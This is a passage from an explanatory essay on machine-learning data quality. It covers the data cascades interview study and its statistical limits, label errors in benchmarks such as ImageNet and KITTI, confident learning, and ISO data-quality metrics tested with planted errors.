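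Finally, a dataset can become useless because nobody wrote down what it contains. A medical robotics team in the United States lost four months of data after its collaborators changed the layout of the records without understanding what the fields were for. Missing metadata (notes on when, where and with what equipment the data was collected) made the damage worse. By contrast, a fish-farming team with a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean took such thorough notes that they included the time of a lunch break. That note later helped the team diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

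The regional differences are consistent with how practitioners obtained their data. Practitioners in the United States mostly started from existing sources such as satellite images and public datasets. Most of those in India and Africa had to collect data from scratch with nurses, farmers or patrollers, which gives more opportunity for conflict over pay and workload. Eight of the 14 practitioners in African countries reported such a conflict, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. These groups are small and worked on different problems, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of location.

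### From a clean photograph to a missed disease

In the paper's best-known example, models for detecting eye disease failed when small specks of dust appeared on the images. Sambasivan and colleagues describe the case in one sentence, but we can reconstruct how such a failure develops from remarks by several health practitioners.

This cascade starts when developers who want their model to perform well collect images in a controlled setting or tell their collectors exactly how to take them. The resulting dataset excludes blurred and dirty images. Every remaining image may be sharp and every label correct, so the dataset would pass an ordinary quality check. But it has a coverage gap, because it contains no images like those from a neglected camera.

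Training a network only on these images doesn't teach it to ignore specks, and testing it on images from the same collection won't reveal the problem.

The model is then used in a clinic. A practitioner in India said that technical errors get through if nobody properly services the hardware for detecting eye disease every 12 months. Other practitioners mentioned fingerprints, shadows, bad lighting and pen marks. When dust settles on the equipment, specks appear in the images and the model misses the disease.

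If staff rely on the result, a patient with a treatable disease goes home without treatment. A practitioner in a West African country said such a mistake could leave the person blind. Sambasivan and colleagues report the model failures but do not report any patient who lost their sight this way.

By now the repair takes much more work than it would have at the start. The team has to find out that dust is the cause, collect and label new images, retrain the model and convince the clinic to trust it again. A few teams avoided this by deliberately adding noisy images to the training data. The practitioner who warned about servicing said that this often lowered the quality of the dataset but made the model better and more robust. "Quality" here evidently meant how clean the images were, and the noisier dataset was better if quality means fitness for use.

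### Why nobody notices for so long

The practitioners had no signal for data problems comparable to the failure a team can usually reproduce by rerunning buggy code. They relied on accuracy and similar scores, which rate the whole system and can be measured only after it is built. Sambasivan and colleagues therefore want the field to develop measures of goodness-of-data.

Some cascades also take time to develop. Lenses get dirty, sensors drift, and regulations change the meaning of a field in a bank's records. One team had buried its water sensors underground, where drift was especially hard to detect. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, Sambasivan's (2021) summary for Google's research blog, reports that drifts take the longest to appear, up to two or three years, because noise in real environments often causes them. They almost always show up after the system is in use. The researchers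 don't report how many cascades took two or three years to appear.

Teams usually discovered problems with domain knowledge after they had built the model, through client complaints or poor performance. They often discovered documentation problems by chance, when somebody looked through the records by hand. Practitioners can only report cascades they have discovered, so some of the 8% who reported none may have had one they didn't yet know about.

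Responsibility for the data also tends to stop where one team hands over to the next. In 2026, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed practitioners who described teams that each owned a source, a model or a check, while nobody owned the chain connecting them. A defect could pass through several stages that all looked correct.

### Why people prefer model work

The title of the 2021 paper comes from a practitioner in India. Interviewees said that building new models led to publications, which led to jobs and status. Work on data was slow and hard to track, and employers rarely rewarded it. Clients expected what some practitioners called magic, and were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling. Some developers responded by tuning the model until it performed well in a demonstration, which can hide weaknesses in the data from clients.

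Training reinforced the habit, because university courses used small, clean datasets that somebody else had prepared. At work, 74% of the practitioners had to collect their own data. A health practitioner in a West African country said that in real life "we never see clean data". Many of the practitioners admitted they were unprepared for collecting data, and some gave up on projects because of it.

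The people who collected the data had even less reason to care about quality. A community health worker in India told a startup founder that the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the data were good. The worker had once collected everything carefully, but got no raise and lost motivation. This was a reasonable response to how the employer had set up the job, and a lecture on the importance of data would probably not have changed it.

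In a few projects, high payments led collectors to gather too many examples, which skewed the dataset. Feedback seems to have worked better in one Indian health project, where collectors became more careful once they could see indicators of data quality while they worked. Sambasivan and colleagues recommend that conferences treat research on data as mainstream, that employers count data work towards promotion, and that developers share credit and benefits with the people who collect the data. These proposals follow from the interviews, but the study did not test whether they reduce cascades.

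### What the 92% can and cannot show

The percentage corresponds to 49 of 53 people. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 97% if they were a random sample of practitioners, but they were not. Sambasivan and colleagues chose people with relevant experience (purposive sampling), partly through personal contacts, and asked for further names (snowball sampling). People who have struggled with data may be more willing to spend 75 minutes talking about it, and may know others who have struggled too.

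The interview topics included the effects of data quality upstream and downstream. This was reasonable for a study of data problems, but it encouraged people to recall such problems. The researchers also derived their definition of a cascade from the same interviews in which they counted cascades. To test the definition properly, they would have needed to settle on it first and then apply it to new projects.

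The category also ranges from wasted effort to harm to patients, so we can't tell from the 92% how many practitioners had seen anyone hurt. The paper's wording also leaves unclear whether the figure refers to one project or to everything a person has worked on. In the second case, the rate per project could be much lower. If cascades independently affected 30% of projects, someone who had worked on seven projects would have about a 92% chance of having seen at least one.

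Two members of the team read all the interviews and built the categories together, but they did not calculate how often independent readers would classify an interview the same way. They considered their codes part of the analytic process, not its product, which is a common position in qualitative research. That position is harder to defend when the study reports the codes as percentages with a decimal place. The pandemic also prevented the researchers from watching anyone work, so the percentages are based on what people said about their own projects.

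The study's most serious gap for the "garbage in, garbage out" argument is that it has no comparison. It didn't include a group of projects with good data practices, and it didn't count failures with other causes, such as programming errors or a badly chosen goal. Perhaps 92% of the same people would also have reported a software bug with compounding effects. The study's 92% figure therefore cannot show that data problems cause more failures than other problems do, or that undervaluing data work causes them.

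Sambasivan and colleagues say that cascades were largely avoidable, and that the teams with the fewest had frequent feedback, close contact with experts, clear documentation and regular checks on incoming data. These practices could well help, but such teams may also have had more money, more time and easier access to experts, conditions the researchers mention.

The individual cases are stronger evidence than the percentage. A position logged once an hour cannot show where someone went between readings, regardless of who reported the problem or how the researchers found that person. Together, the cases establish that data defects can go unnoticed until late in a project, and that this happens in many fields and on three continents, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

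### The same pattern in the car industry

Carmakers buy much of their data and labelling from other companies, so a cascade can begin before anyone records an image. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry. The companies found it hard to specify what data and labels they needed, and they had no common measure of whether a dataset contained enough variety. Their usual purchasing arrangements also made it difficult to develop data-dependent software together.

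Instructions can then change on their way to the annotators. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, who described how annotation errors arise and spread. A university researcher said that carmakers may not share their requirements directly with suppliers, and that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. The researcher also recalled confusion over whether annotators should mark a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant.

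That question shows how an organisational problem causes labelling errors. If each annotator guesses separately, the errors will be at least partly random. They become systematic if a supervisor gives all the annotators the same wrong rule, although the labels would then agree more and so appear to be of higher quality.

Several of the experts described conditions that let such mistakes persist. Annotators often didn't know what the data were for, and some said they could do better if they knew. A quality expert at one annotation company said annotators repeated their mistakes because there was no feedback loop. Software now suggests many labels in advance, and people sometimes approve them without really checking. One team used a list of object classes from the United States that had no entry for trams, an omission that matters in many European cities.

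Saeeda and colleagues improved on the 2021 method in one respect, by having two researchers code every transcript independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the team kept only the errors that came up more than three times, which reduced 64 candidates to 18. The resulting list shows which problems experts talk about most, and could leave out a rare but very dangerous error. The study also relies on experts' accounts. The researchers did not follow particular wrong labels through training and into a car, as the NVIDIA engineers partly did when they traced a jittering path back to its labels.

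### What practitioners across the EU reported

Two studies from one group at the University of Amsterdam cover a wider range of industries. The larger one, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries, starting in November 2024. When asked about their problems with data, 43% chose missing critical values, 41% a lack of documentation, 33% incorrect values and 30% biased data. The most common reason for dealing with data problems, chosen by 68%, was their possible effect on the model's performance scores.

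The documentation figure is about twice the 20.8% from 2021, but this doesn't mean that documentation has got worse, because the earlier figure counts people who described a cascade that started with poor documentation, while the European respondents only had to tick a box for a current challenge. The 68% fits the complaint that the model gets all the attention, but it also suggests that many practitioners understand that better data make a better model.

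In the survey, respondents who had procedures for representing groups fairly were more likely to report biased data as a problem (a correlation of about 0.58). Teams probably adopt these procedures where bias is already visible or severe, and the researchers don't conclude that the procedures fail. For the same reason, a simple comparison of careful and careless teams could make good documentation or monitoring look useless, or hide how much it helps.

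The second study, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026), shows more of how data problems spread. It reports interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. One said that by the time data arrived from the upstream team, nobody really knew who had validated what. The upstream teams didn't always know which details mattered to the model, so they couldn't write sensible checks. Another practitioner joked that to reconstruct one dataset's full history, you would have to chase down five teams and seven tools. One engineer's team diagrammed where its data came from only when something had gone wrong.

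The interviewees also described data work as invisible, unrewarded and short of resources, almost the same complaint as in 2021. One engineer said that when a model performed badly for a particular group of people, the business still wanted to release it, and the decision became a negotiation. Legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, had added a new reason to care about data, but people often acted on them only when an audit approached. In one case, the technical team thought the lawyers were reviewing a procedure, while the lawyers thought the technical team was controlling it.

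Both studies have familiar weaknesses. The survey spread through professional contacts and online communities, and its results include only 185 of the 250 people who started it. Its questions covered separate problems and did not trace any of them from cause to effect. Wang and Groth recruited people partly because they worked with personal data or high-risk systems, and four of the 14 were legal and compliance staff at audit firms. The researchers could not check participants' accounts against the companies' own systems.

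In later studies, people in different industries and countries still describe defects that start early, cross several teams and become visible late, and say that preventing them brings little reward. None of these studies repeated the 2021 count, so it is unknown whether cascades are more or less common than they were in 2020.

Both studies found that data defects spread through projects, but they explain the spread differently. Sambasivan and colleagues mostly blame habits that undervalue data. Gopinath and colleagues heard of defects that spread even in mature car-industry settings, where people took data seriously. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data gave a driving model a directional bias. Gopinath and colleagues think such defects spread because they become hard to trace once a model has learned from them. If they are right, better pay and recognition for data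 work would prevent some cascades, but companies would also need someone responsible for the whole path from the recorded image to the car's behaviour.

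## Why a good test score says little about the data

In the data cascades study, practitioners judged their data by how well the model scored, which Sambasivan and colleagues think is a mistake. The usual scores measure goodness-of-fit, which is how well a model's outputs match a given dataset. They don't measure goodness-of-data, which is how faithfully and validly the dataset represents what it stands for. A model can therefore fit its dataset almost perfectly even if the dataset represents the world poorly.

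### What accuracy, F1 and AUC compare

The argument begins with how the scores work. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model's answer equals the label. F1 combines two quantities. For a pedestrian detector, precision $P$ is the share of its "pedestrian" answers that match the label, and recall $R$ is the share of labelled pedestrians that it finds. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

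which is low if either quantity is low. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the detector gives a random patch labelled "pedestrian" a higher pedestrian score than a random patch labelled "background". All three scores treat the labels as the truth. If an annotator has marked a pedestrian as "background", a detector that finds this person loses points.

Developers usually pick test examples at random from the same dataset they train on, so both parts come from the same cameras, streets and annotators. The random split spreads any systematic error or coverage gap evenly between them. In nuScenes, a public dataset of street scenes, annotators labelled points measured by lidar, a laser scanner. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) reports wrong annotations for 5.53% of the points in the training part and 5.69% in the part used for testing.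 The study removed these points from training but kept them in the test, and gives this as a reason its models scored slightly low.

A defect shared by the training and test data may not change the test score, and a network can even score higher by learning it. Sambasivan and colleagues wanted a separate measure of the data, but wrote in 2021 that "there are no standardised metrics for characterising the goodness-of-data". Research on such metrics had begun, but few developers used them.

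In *Data Excellence for AI*, Aroyo, Lease and colleagues (2021) make the same argument, but two of them also worked on the interview study, so this isn't independent support. They define fidelity as how well a dataset represents reality, and validity as how well the data explain things related to the phenomenon they capture. Researchers can check validity against an outside measure, as when education researchers study whether grades correlate with external indicators of how students do. Aroyo and colleagues also complain that data quality is often "circularly defined" in terms of the labels developers use to test their models.

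### A model that predicts poaching

Sambasivan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether poachers are likely to target a location. Developers can train it on some records of past poaching attempts and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the model fits the records, but not whether the records are a fair sample of poaching.

Suppose poachers attack 1,000 times in a year, and rangers record only the 200 attacks near roads. The developers hold back 40 of these for testing, and the model correctly predicts 36, so its measured recall is 90%. If it misses all 800 attacks away from the roads, its real recall is about 18%. A larger held-out set from the same records would only give a more precise estimate of recall near roads.

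Similarly, after a conservation team in India deployed its model, patrollers said that the predicted locations were wrong. The team then learned that most of the poaching attacks were missing from its data. If the patrollers, who were already short of resources, had concentrated on the predicted locations, poachers could have moved elsewhere.

Other wildlife practitioners found out late that their datasets lacked basic facts, such as where the water sources were, or whether a person in the records was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher. The held-out records lacked the same facts, so no score computed from them could have revealed the gap.

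### Why performance is a poor measure of data quality

A model's test score depends on the data, the network's architecture, the settings developers chose and the training procedure. In *Metric Hub*, a paper that presents a library of data quality metrics for medical AI, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) object to the still common practice of judging data good or bad by how well a model performs. A low score may come from a badly designed model, and a high one from a test that doesn't resemble the clinic or from an artefact in the images that happens to correlate with the right answer.

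They also point out that better data can lower the score. Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 950 of 1,000 daytime test images right, or 95%. The team then adds night scenes to the training data and 250 night images to the test. The retrained detector gets 945 daytime images and 200 night images right, or 91.6%. The old detector, which was not trained on night scenes, might have got 75 of the night images right and scored 82% on the new test. The retrained detector is much more useful for a car that drives at night, but a manager who compares 95% with 91.6% will conclude that the new data did harm.

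This objection is strongest when the test changes along with the training data, and weaker for a benchmark such as DataComp-LM, which changes only the training data. Even there, the comparison shows which of two training sets suits that test, so any defect in the test also affects the result.

### How wrong test labels can favour the worse model

Suppose that 6% of the labels in a test set are wrong. Model A gives the right answer on 95% of the correctly labelled images and 95% of the mislabelled ones. Model B is also right on 95% of the correctly labelled images, but it has learned the annotators' habits, so it repeats the wrong label on half of the mislabelled images and gets the other half right. The table gives each result as a percentage of the whole test set.

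| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on correctly labelled images | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong label | 0 | 3.0 |
| Measured accuracy | 89.3 | 92.3 |
| Right answers on mislabelled images | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| True accuracy | 95.0 | 92.3 |

The test puts B three points ahead, although A is really 2.7 points better. (This assumes that A's few mistakes on mislabelled images don't happen to match the wrong labels.) In general, if a share $q$ of the labels is wrong, and a model repeats the wrong label on a share $r$ of those images and gives the right answer on a share $c$, then

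$$\text{measured accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=q\,(r-c).$$

For B, $r$ and $c$ are both 0.5, so its measured accuracy is correct. A's measured accuracy is 5.7 points too low because A is almost always right where the annotators were wrong.

If the errors in the test labels are purely random, no model can predict them, so every good model's score drops by about the same amount and the ranking of models stays fairly reliable. The ranking becomes unreliable when the training and test labels share a systematic error that some models learn better than others.

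The formula also implies that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy on those images by at most $q$. The error from a coverage gap has no comparable limit unless somebody knows how often the missing situation occurs in use, and you can't work that out from the test set.

### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors often let a trained model pick out the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turned this idea into a method for estimating how many labels are wrong and which ones. It works as follows:

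1. Split the dataset into parts, four in their experiments. For each part, train a model on the others and record the probability it gives to every class for each example. No example then gets its probabilities from a model that could have memorised its label.
2. Calculate a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. If the model is typically 80% sure about patches labelled "pedestrian" and 60% sure about those labelled "cyclist", the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.6.
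3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one as the likely true class. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count how many examples with each label seem to belong to each class. This table of counts is called the confident joint.
5. Scale the counts to make up for the examples left out, so that they add up to the real number of labels in each class. The share that falls outside the matching pairs is the estimated error rate.
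6. Rank the suspects by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative, then remove them or send them to human reviewers.

Confident learning ignores predictions whose probability is below the threshold for their class. For example, a patch labelled "cyclist" may get a probability of 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.40 for "cyclist". A check that took the most probable class would flag the patch, but confident learning leaves it out because neither probability reaches its threshold. If the patch got 0.85 for "pedestrian", the method would count it as a likely error.

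Suppose 1,000 patches have the label "cyclist", and the method counts 600 as cyclists and 200 as pedestrians. Scaling these counts to add up to 1,000 gives 750 and 250. If another 9,000 patches have the label "pedestrian", and their scaled counts are 8,910 pedestrians and 90 cyclists, then an estimated 250 + 90 = 340 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, or 3.4%. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", which is a broader class.

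Confident learning provably finds the label errors exactly under certain conditions, and can do so even if the model's probabilities are somewhat off. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on anything else in the image. This condition fails in the earlier example of people pushing bicycles, whom annotators mislabel far more often than other pedestrians. Confident learning may then accept the wrong labels and flag the correct ones.

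### What the 2021 audit found about rankings

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, which confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The average error rate across the datasets was at least 3.3%. Rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick drawings, and ImageNet's was about 6%.

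The paper found that correcting the labels in the full ImageNet test set left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, although it is known for showing that label errors change which model comes first. The ranking changed drastically only on the images whose labels had been corrected. On those images, a large network called NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. For ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test set, the share of such images would have to rise from 2.9% to about 9%.

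Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn systematic label errors that smaller ones miss, as the example of people pushing bicycles would lead one to expect. However, they used a ResNet-50 to find ImageNet's errors and propose the corrections. The corrected images are therefore ones where crowd workers chose that network's label over the original, which gives the network, and probably the smaller ResNet, an advantage on those images.

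Their method also missed many errors. Experts found problems with 16% of a sample of ImageNet labels that it had not flagged, which would bring the total to about 20%. But in more than half of those cases, the given label and another one both applied, so the 20% includes many labels that were incomplete rather than false.

### How current benchmarks stand

ImageNet is still the most common test in image recognition, and a new audit found more problems with it than the 2021 audit did. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators label all 50,000 test images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

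Two of the models they tested behaved rather like A and B. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Part of this rise comes from a more lenient scoring rule that accepts any valid label, so the images with exactly one valid label make a fairer comparison. Among these, EVA-02 was far ahead where the original label was correct (96.9% against 80.9%), but GPT-5.4 was ahead where it was wrong (46.1% against 35.6%). EVA-02 remains the better classifier overall, but the old labels exaggerated its lead. However, the annotators could see suggestions from AI models, which may have biased the new labels towards such models' answers.

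When models do very well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the images that models still get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows that this also collects label errors. Of the ImageNet images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, according to the new annotations. These figures imply that every classifier got about 21% of mislabelled images wrong, compared with fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones. An engineer who gathers difficult road scenes by looking for a detector's failures could also collect label errors.

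The consequences for published benchmarks vary. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. But when Guo scored models against corrected labels for these images, the best model's accuracy changed by only about one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. ImageNet-A, another set built from model failures, has a label error rate of about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's. People selected clear images of single objects for it after the models had failed on them, which may have helped keep the rate down.

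The clearest evidence about pedestrian labels in driving data comes from KITTI, a 2012 dataset of street scenes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) built more reliable labels for its pedestrians. Several annotators searched each image, and groups of 11 then answered simple questions about each box, such as whether it contained a real human. In 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels, the team found 228 people with no label and 156 with a badly placed box. These counts exclude very small figures and the "don't care" regions, where KITTI's makers deliberately left objects unlabelled. Even when the team counted only the clearest cases, 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

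Automatic checks would not have fixed this, because their detectors missed up to 44% of the errors, or up to 66% when the team included the smallest figures. Cheap relabelling introduced more errors than it removed.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the work to all of KITTI's main classes and to three other datasets. Objects missing from the labels were the main defect in all four datasets. The new labels lowered most scores on two everyday-photo datasets by a few points and left the detector rankings mostly unchanged, but they overturned the ranking on KITTI. There, RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on a standard detection score, while Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, rose from 29.2 to 39.4.

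Much of this fall comes from a change in the task, because the new labels include objects in the "don't care" regions, which the trained detectors never had to report. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that detectors learn which people and cars the annotators skipped. Under a stricter definition that counts only large, unambiguous objects, the share of missing labels in KITTI drops from 57.4% to 2.4%. Still, it is dangerous for a car to ignore a pedestrian who is close enough to matter, whether the annotators left the person out by policy or by mistake.

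Some systematic errors in driving data have a purely physical cause. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car on a highway can travel three metres in that time. Annotators draw a box around the points the laser hit, but the dataset gives every box in a scan the same timestamp. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) estimated each object's motion and used it to shift the boxes to where the objects should have been at that moment. They found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes and a private one.

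A network trained on misplaced boxes would tend to misplace its own, and a test with the same flaw would give it a higher score for doing so. The effect on benchmark scores was larger than the typical improvement of a new leading method over the previous one. The flaw is greatest for fast vehicles because they move furthest during a scan, whereas a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers only 14 centimetres.

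### What an independent test set requires

A test set collected independently, in the conditions of use, can reveal defects that a held-out part of the same dataset can't, because the held-out part shares them. The Indian patrollers provided something like this, because their knowledge of attacks didn't come from the dataset. Images from an ordinary clinic would also have shown that the eye-disease models failed on specks of dust. Sambasivan and colleagues' argument is therefore much weaker against a well-designed field test than against the usual random split.

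New images alone do not make a test set independent of an existing one. ImageNetV2 used fresh photographs but kept ImageNet's classes and its collection and labelling procedures, and models trained on ImageNet scored 11–14 points lower on it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes the drop to images with several valid labels, where a model can give a correct answer and still be marked wrong, rather than to the models or their training data. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong.

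For a pedestrian detector, the team would have to record the test images with the cameras the car will use, on the roads and at the hours it will drive. It would also need annotators who work from the safety requirement and not from the instructions used to label the training data. Otherwise, a rule that overlooks people half hidden by parked cars would cause the same errors in both the training and test labels. Several people should judge each doubtful case, and for positions, a separate measurement would be better than another person's judgment. The team must also avoid using the test set during development. If it repeatedly picks the model that scores best on that set, it will gradually fit its choices to the mistakes in the set.

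The test has to be large as well. If 10 patches in 100,000 show a wheelchair user, an independent set of 10,000 patches will contain about one. To collect 300 such patches, the team would need around three million patches in total. Even if the detector found all 300 people, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1% of wheelchair users.

A poor result on such a test would show that something is wrong, but the team would still have to find out whether the cause was the data or the model. A good result would apply only to the conditions in the test. Someone therefore has to judge how well those images represent the roads where the car will drive, because the accuracy score doesn't measure that part of goodness-of-data.

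## Ways to measure data quality directly

Engineers would like to measure a dataset's quality directly instead of relying on somebody's judgment. Two international standards now contain metrics for this. ISO/IEC 25024, which covers data in general, already existed when Sambasivan and colleagues complained in 2021 that there were no standardised metrics, and ISO/IEC 5259-2 added metrics for machine learning in 2024. The complaint is therefore no longer literally true, but a standard metric helps developers only if they can work out how to calculate it and the result is related to how the trained network will behave.

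### From dimensions to metrics

Wang and Strong defined data quality as fitness for use. They surveyed people who worked with data and in 1996 published a list of 15 dimensions, or named aspects, of data quality, such as accuracy and completeness. Some dimensions concern the data alone, while others concern how well the data suit a task, how clearly they are presented and how easily users can get them.

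*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since proposed more than 200 dimensions, and that sources often define the same one differently. The standard ISO/IEC 25012 has 15 dimensions, five of which describe the data themselves. It defines accuracy as the degree to which data correctly represent the true value of something, and completeness as the degree to which all expected values are there.

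Such definitions don't produce a number. For that, engineers need a data quality metric, a function that scores one dimension, usually from 0 to 1. Most of the metrics in the two ISO standards have the form

$$X=\frac{A}{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of elements to which a requirement applies and $A$ is the number of those that meet it.

Suppose a team has six image patches and requires every distance to lie between 0 and 100 metres.

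| Patch | Label | Light | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian | day | 12 |
| 2 | pedestrian | day | 8 |
| 3 | background | day | 30 |
| 4 | pedestrain | day | 15 |
| 5 | background | (empty) | 1,400 |
| 6 | background | day | 20 |

Excluding the patch numbers, 17 of the table's 18 cells contain a value, so value completeness is 0.94. Five of the six rows have no empty cells, so record completeness is 0.83. Every patch has a label, so label completeness is 1. The distance column scores 0.83 for range because 1,400 metres is outside the permitted interval.

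If patch 6 shows a person half hidden behind a parked car, the four scores stay the same. The table also contains no patch known to come from a night drive, and the scores don't reflect that gap.

### A formula with a missing step

ISO/IEC 25024 defines syntactic accuracy as the number of syntactically accurate values divided by the number of values that ought to be syntactically accurate. It gives no rule for deciding whether a value is syntactically accurate, so two engineers can both follow the standard and score the same labels differently. If one accepts only the words "pedestrian" and "background", the misspelt label in patch 4 fails and the labels score 5/6, but if the other accepts any string of letters, they score 6/6.

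Jung and colleagues think gaps like this explain why practitioners hardly use the ISO metrics. Many use popular software that checks for empty cells or unusual values. But they have to write the rules themselves, and the results don't match the standard dimensions and can't be compared between tools. When three organisations tried an assessment based on the standards, collecting the rules took longer than any other step.

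To find out how much of this work a program could do, Jung and colleagues sorted the metrics by the information they need:

- Some need only the data. A program can count empty cells, for example, or compare the brightness of images and the number of images in each category.
- Others need a reference, such as a list of permitted values, a valid range or an expected distribution. A program can learn it from a clean dataset, or an expert can set it.
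- The rest need human judgment, so a program cannot calculate them. One example is whether people can understand the symbols in the data.

The team then wrote dqmeasure, an open-source library that implements 20 of the metrics. Seven need only the data, and 13 also need a reference. To measure syntactic accuracy, the library records every value that occurs in a column of the clean dataset and accepts only those values. To measure semantic accuracy, or whether a value is true rather than just well formed, it uses a large language model to judge each value in the context of the rest of its record.

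### Testing the metrics with planted errors

Jung and colleagues first tried the library on a 1,000-row hospital table that researchers often use to test data-cleaning methods. They used 800 rows to set the metrics' references. In the other 200, they planted six types of errors, including typing errors, empty cells and values in the wrong unit, and corrupted up to half the cells in a column. At least four metrics responded to each type.

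Syntactic accuracy fell by 0.488 when half the values contained typing errors, but by only 0.004 when the team swapped half the values for others from the same column. This weak response to swapped values is a serious limitation for a pedestrian dataset, because "background" is a correctly spelt, permitted label even when the picture shows a person.

The language-model metric did detect the swaps, and its score fell by 0.567. But it is slow. Jung and colleagues estimate that it would take about two weeks to score a table of 41 million taxi trips, while each of the other metrics they timed took less than two minutes. It also relies on the other cells in a record to identify implausible values. To check an image label in the same way, a model would have to process the image, and it might miss the same half-hidden pedestrian that the annotator missed.

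One metric's score rose as the data got worse. The metric counts the values that occur exactly once in their column. This makes sense for identification numbers, since two patients should not share one, but most columns in the hospital table contain categories that repeat, and a typing error turns a common value into a unique one. With typing errors in half the cells, the score rose by 0.376. The code worked as intended, but a team monitoring this score would have concluded that its data were improving.

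A second experiment compared the scores with the performance of a classifier that predicted whether a patient had fallen, using 745,380 synthetic patient records. The team planted errors that imitated real mistakes. For example, they subtracted 100 years from some patients' ages, as might happen in a system that stores only the last two digits of a birth year.

| Corrupted cells | Classifier's AUC | Ages in valid range | Value completeness | Syntactic accuracy |
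|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.879 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.900 | 0.535 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.776 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.975 |

The scores and the AUC fell together, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers raised the error rate, which affected both. A team with a different dataset can't use the table to predict the AUC from a completeness of 0.583. Record completeness was 0 even before the researchers planted any errors, because every row had at least one empty cell, yet the classifier did best on that data.

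The classifier also learned from clean records. Jung and colleagues put the errors only into the test records, so the fall from 0.879 to 0.776 measures the harm from giving a trained model faulty inputs, not from training it on faulty data. To test the first premise of the "garbage in, garbage out" argument, they would have to corrupt the training records and leave the test records clean.

### Why representativeness resists measurement

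Jung and colleagues classify the representativeness ratio in ISO/IEC 5259-2 as a metric that requires human judgment. This is the most important result in their classification for finding coverage gaps. A program can count the night images in a dataset, but someone has to supply information about how much of the driving will take place at night, and about kinds of situation that nobody recorded, because the dataset doesn't contain it.

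Any metric that learns from a clean reference dataset inherits that dataset's gaps. For instance, dqmeasure scores a column's distribution as 1 minus its distance from the reference distribution. If every reference image was taken in the daytime, a new dataset with only daytime images scores 1. A dataset with 80% daytime and 20% night-time images is at a distance of 0.2 and scores only 0.8, even though it includes the night-time images that the reference lacks.

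Engineers can measure data quality better if they first list the conditions that matter. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes. These make 18 full combinations, but a realistic list of conditions would produce far too many to check. The metric therefore counts only pairs of conditions, such as "rainy and tarmac", of which the example has 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. One image of a sunny, straight stone road and another of a rainy, curvy tarmac road cover six of the 21 pairs, for a score of 0.29. A third image, of a cloudy, curvy mud road, raises the score to 0.43.

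With 20 conditions of five values each, there would be about 95 trillion combinations but only 4,750 pairs. The saving has a cost, which a smaller example makes clear. Suppose the conditions are day or night, dry or rainy, and pedestrian present or absent. Four images can cover all 12 pairs:

| Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| day | dry | no |
| day | rainy | yes |
| night | dry | yes |
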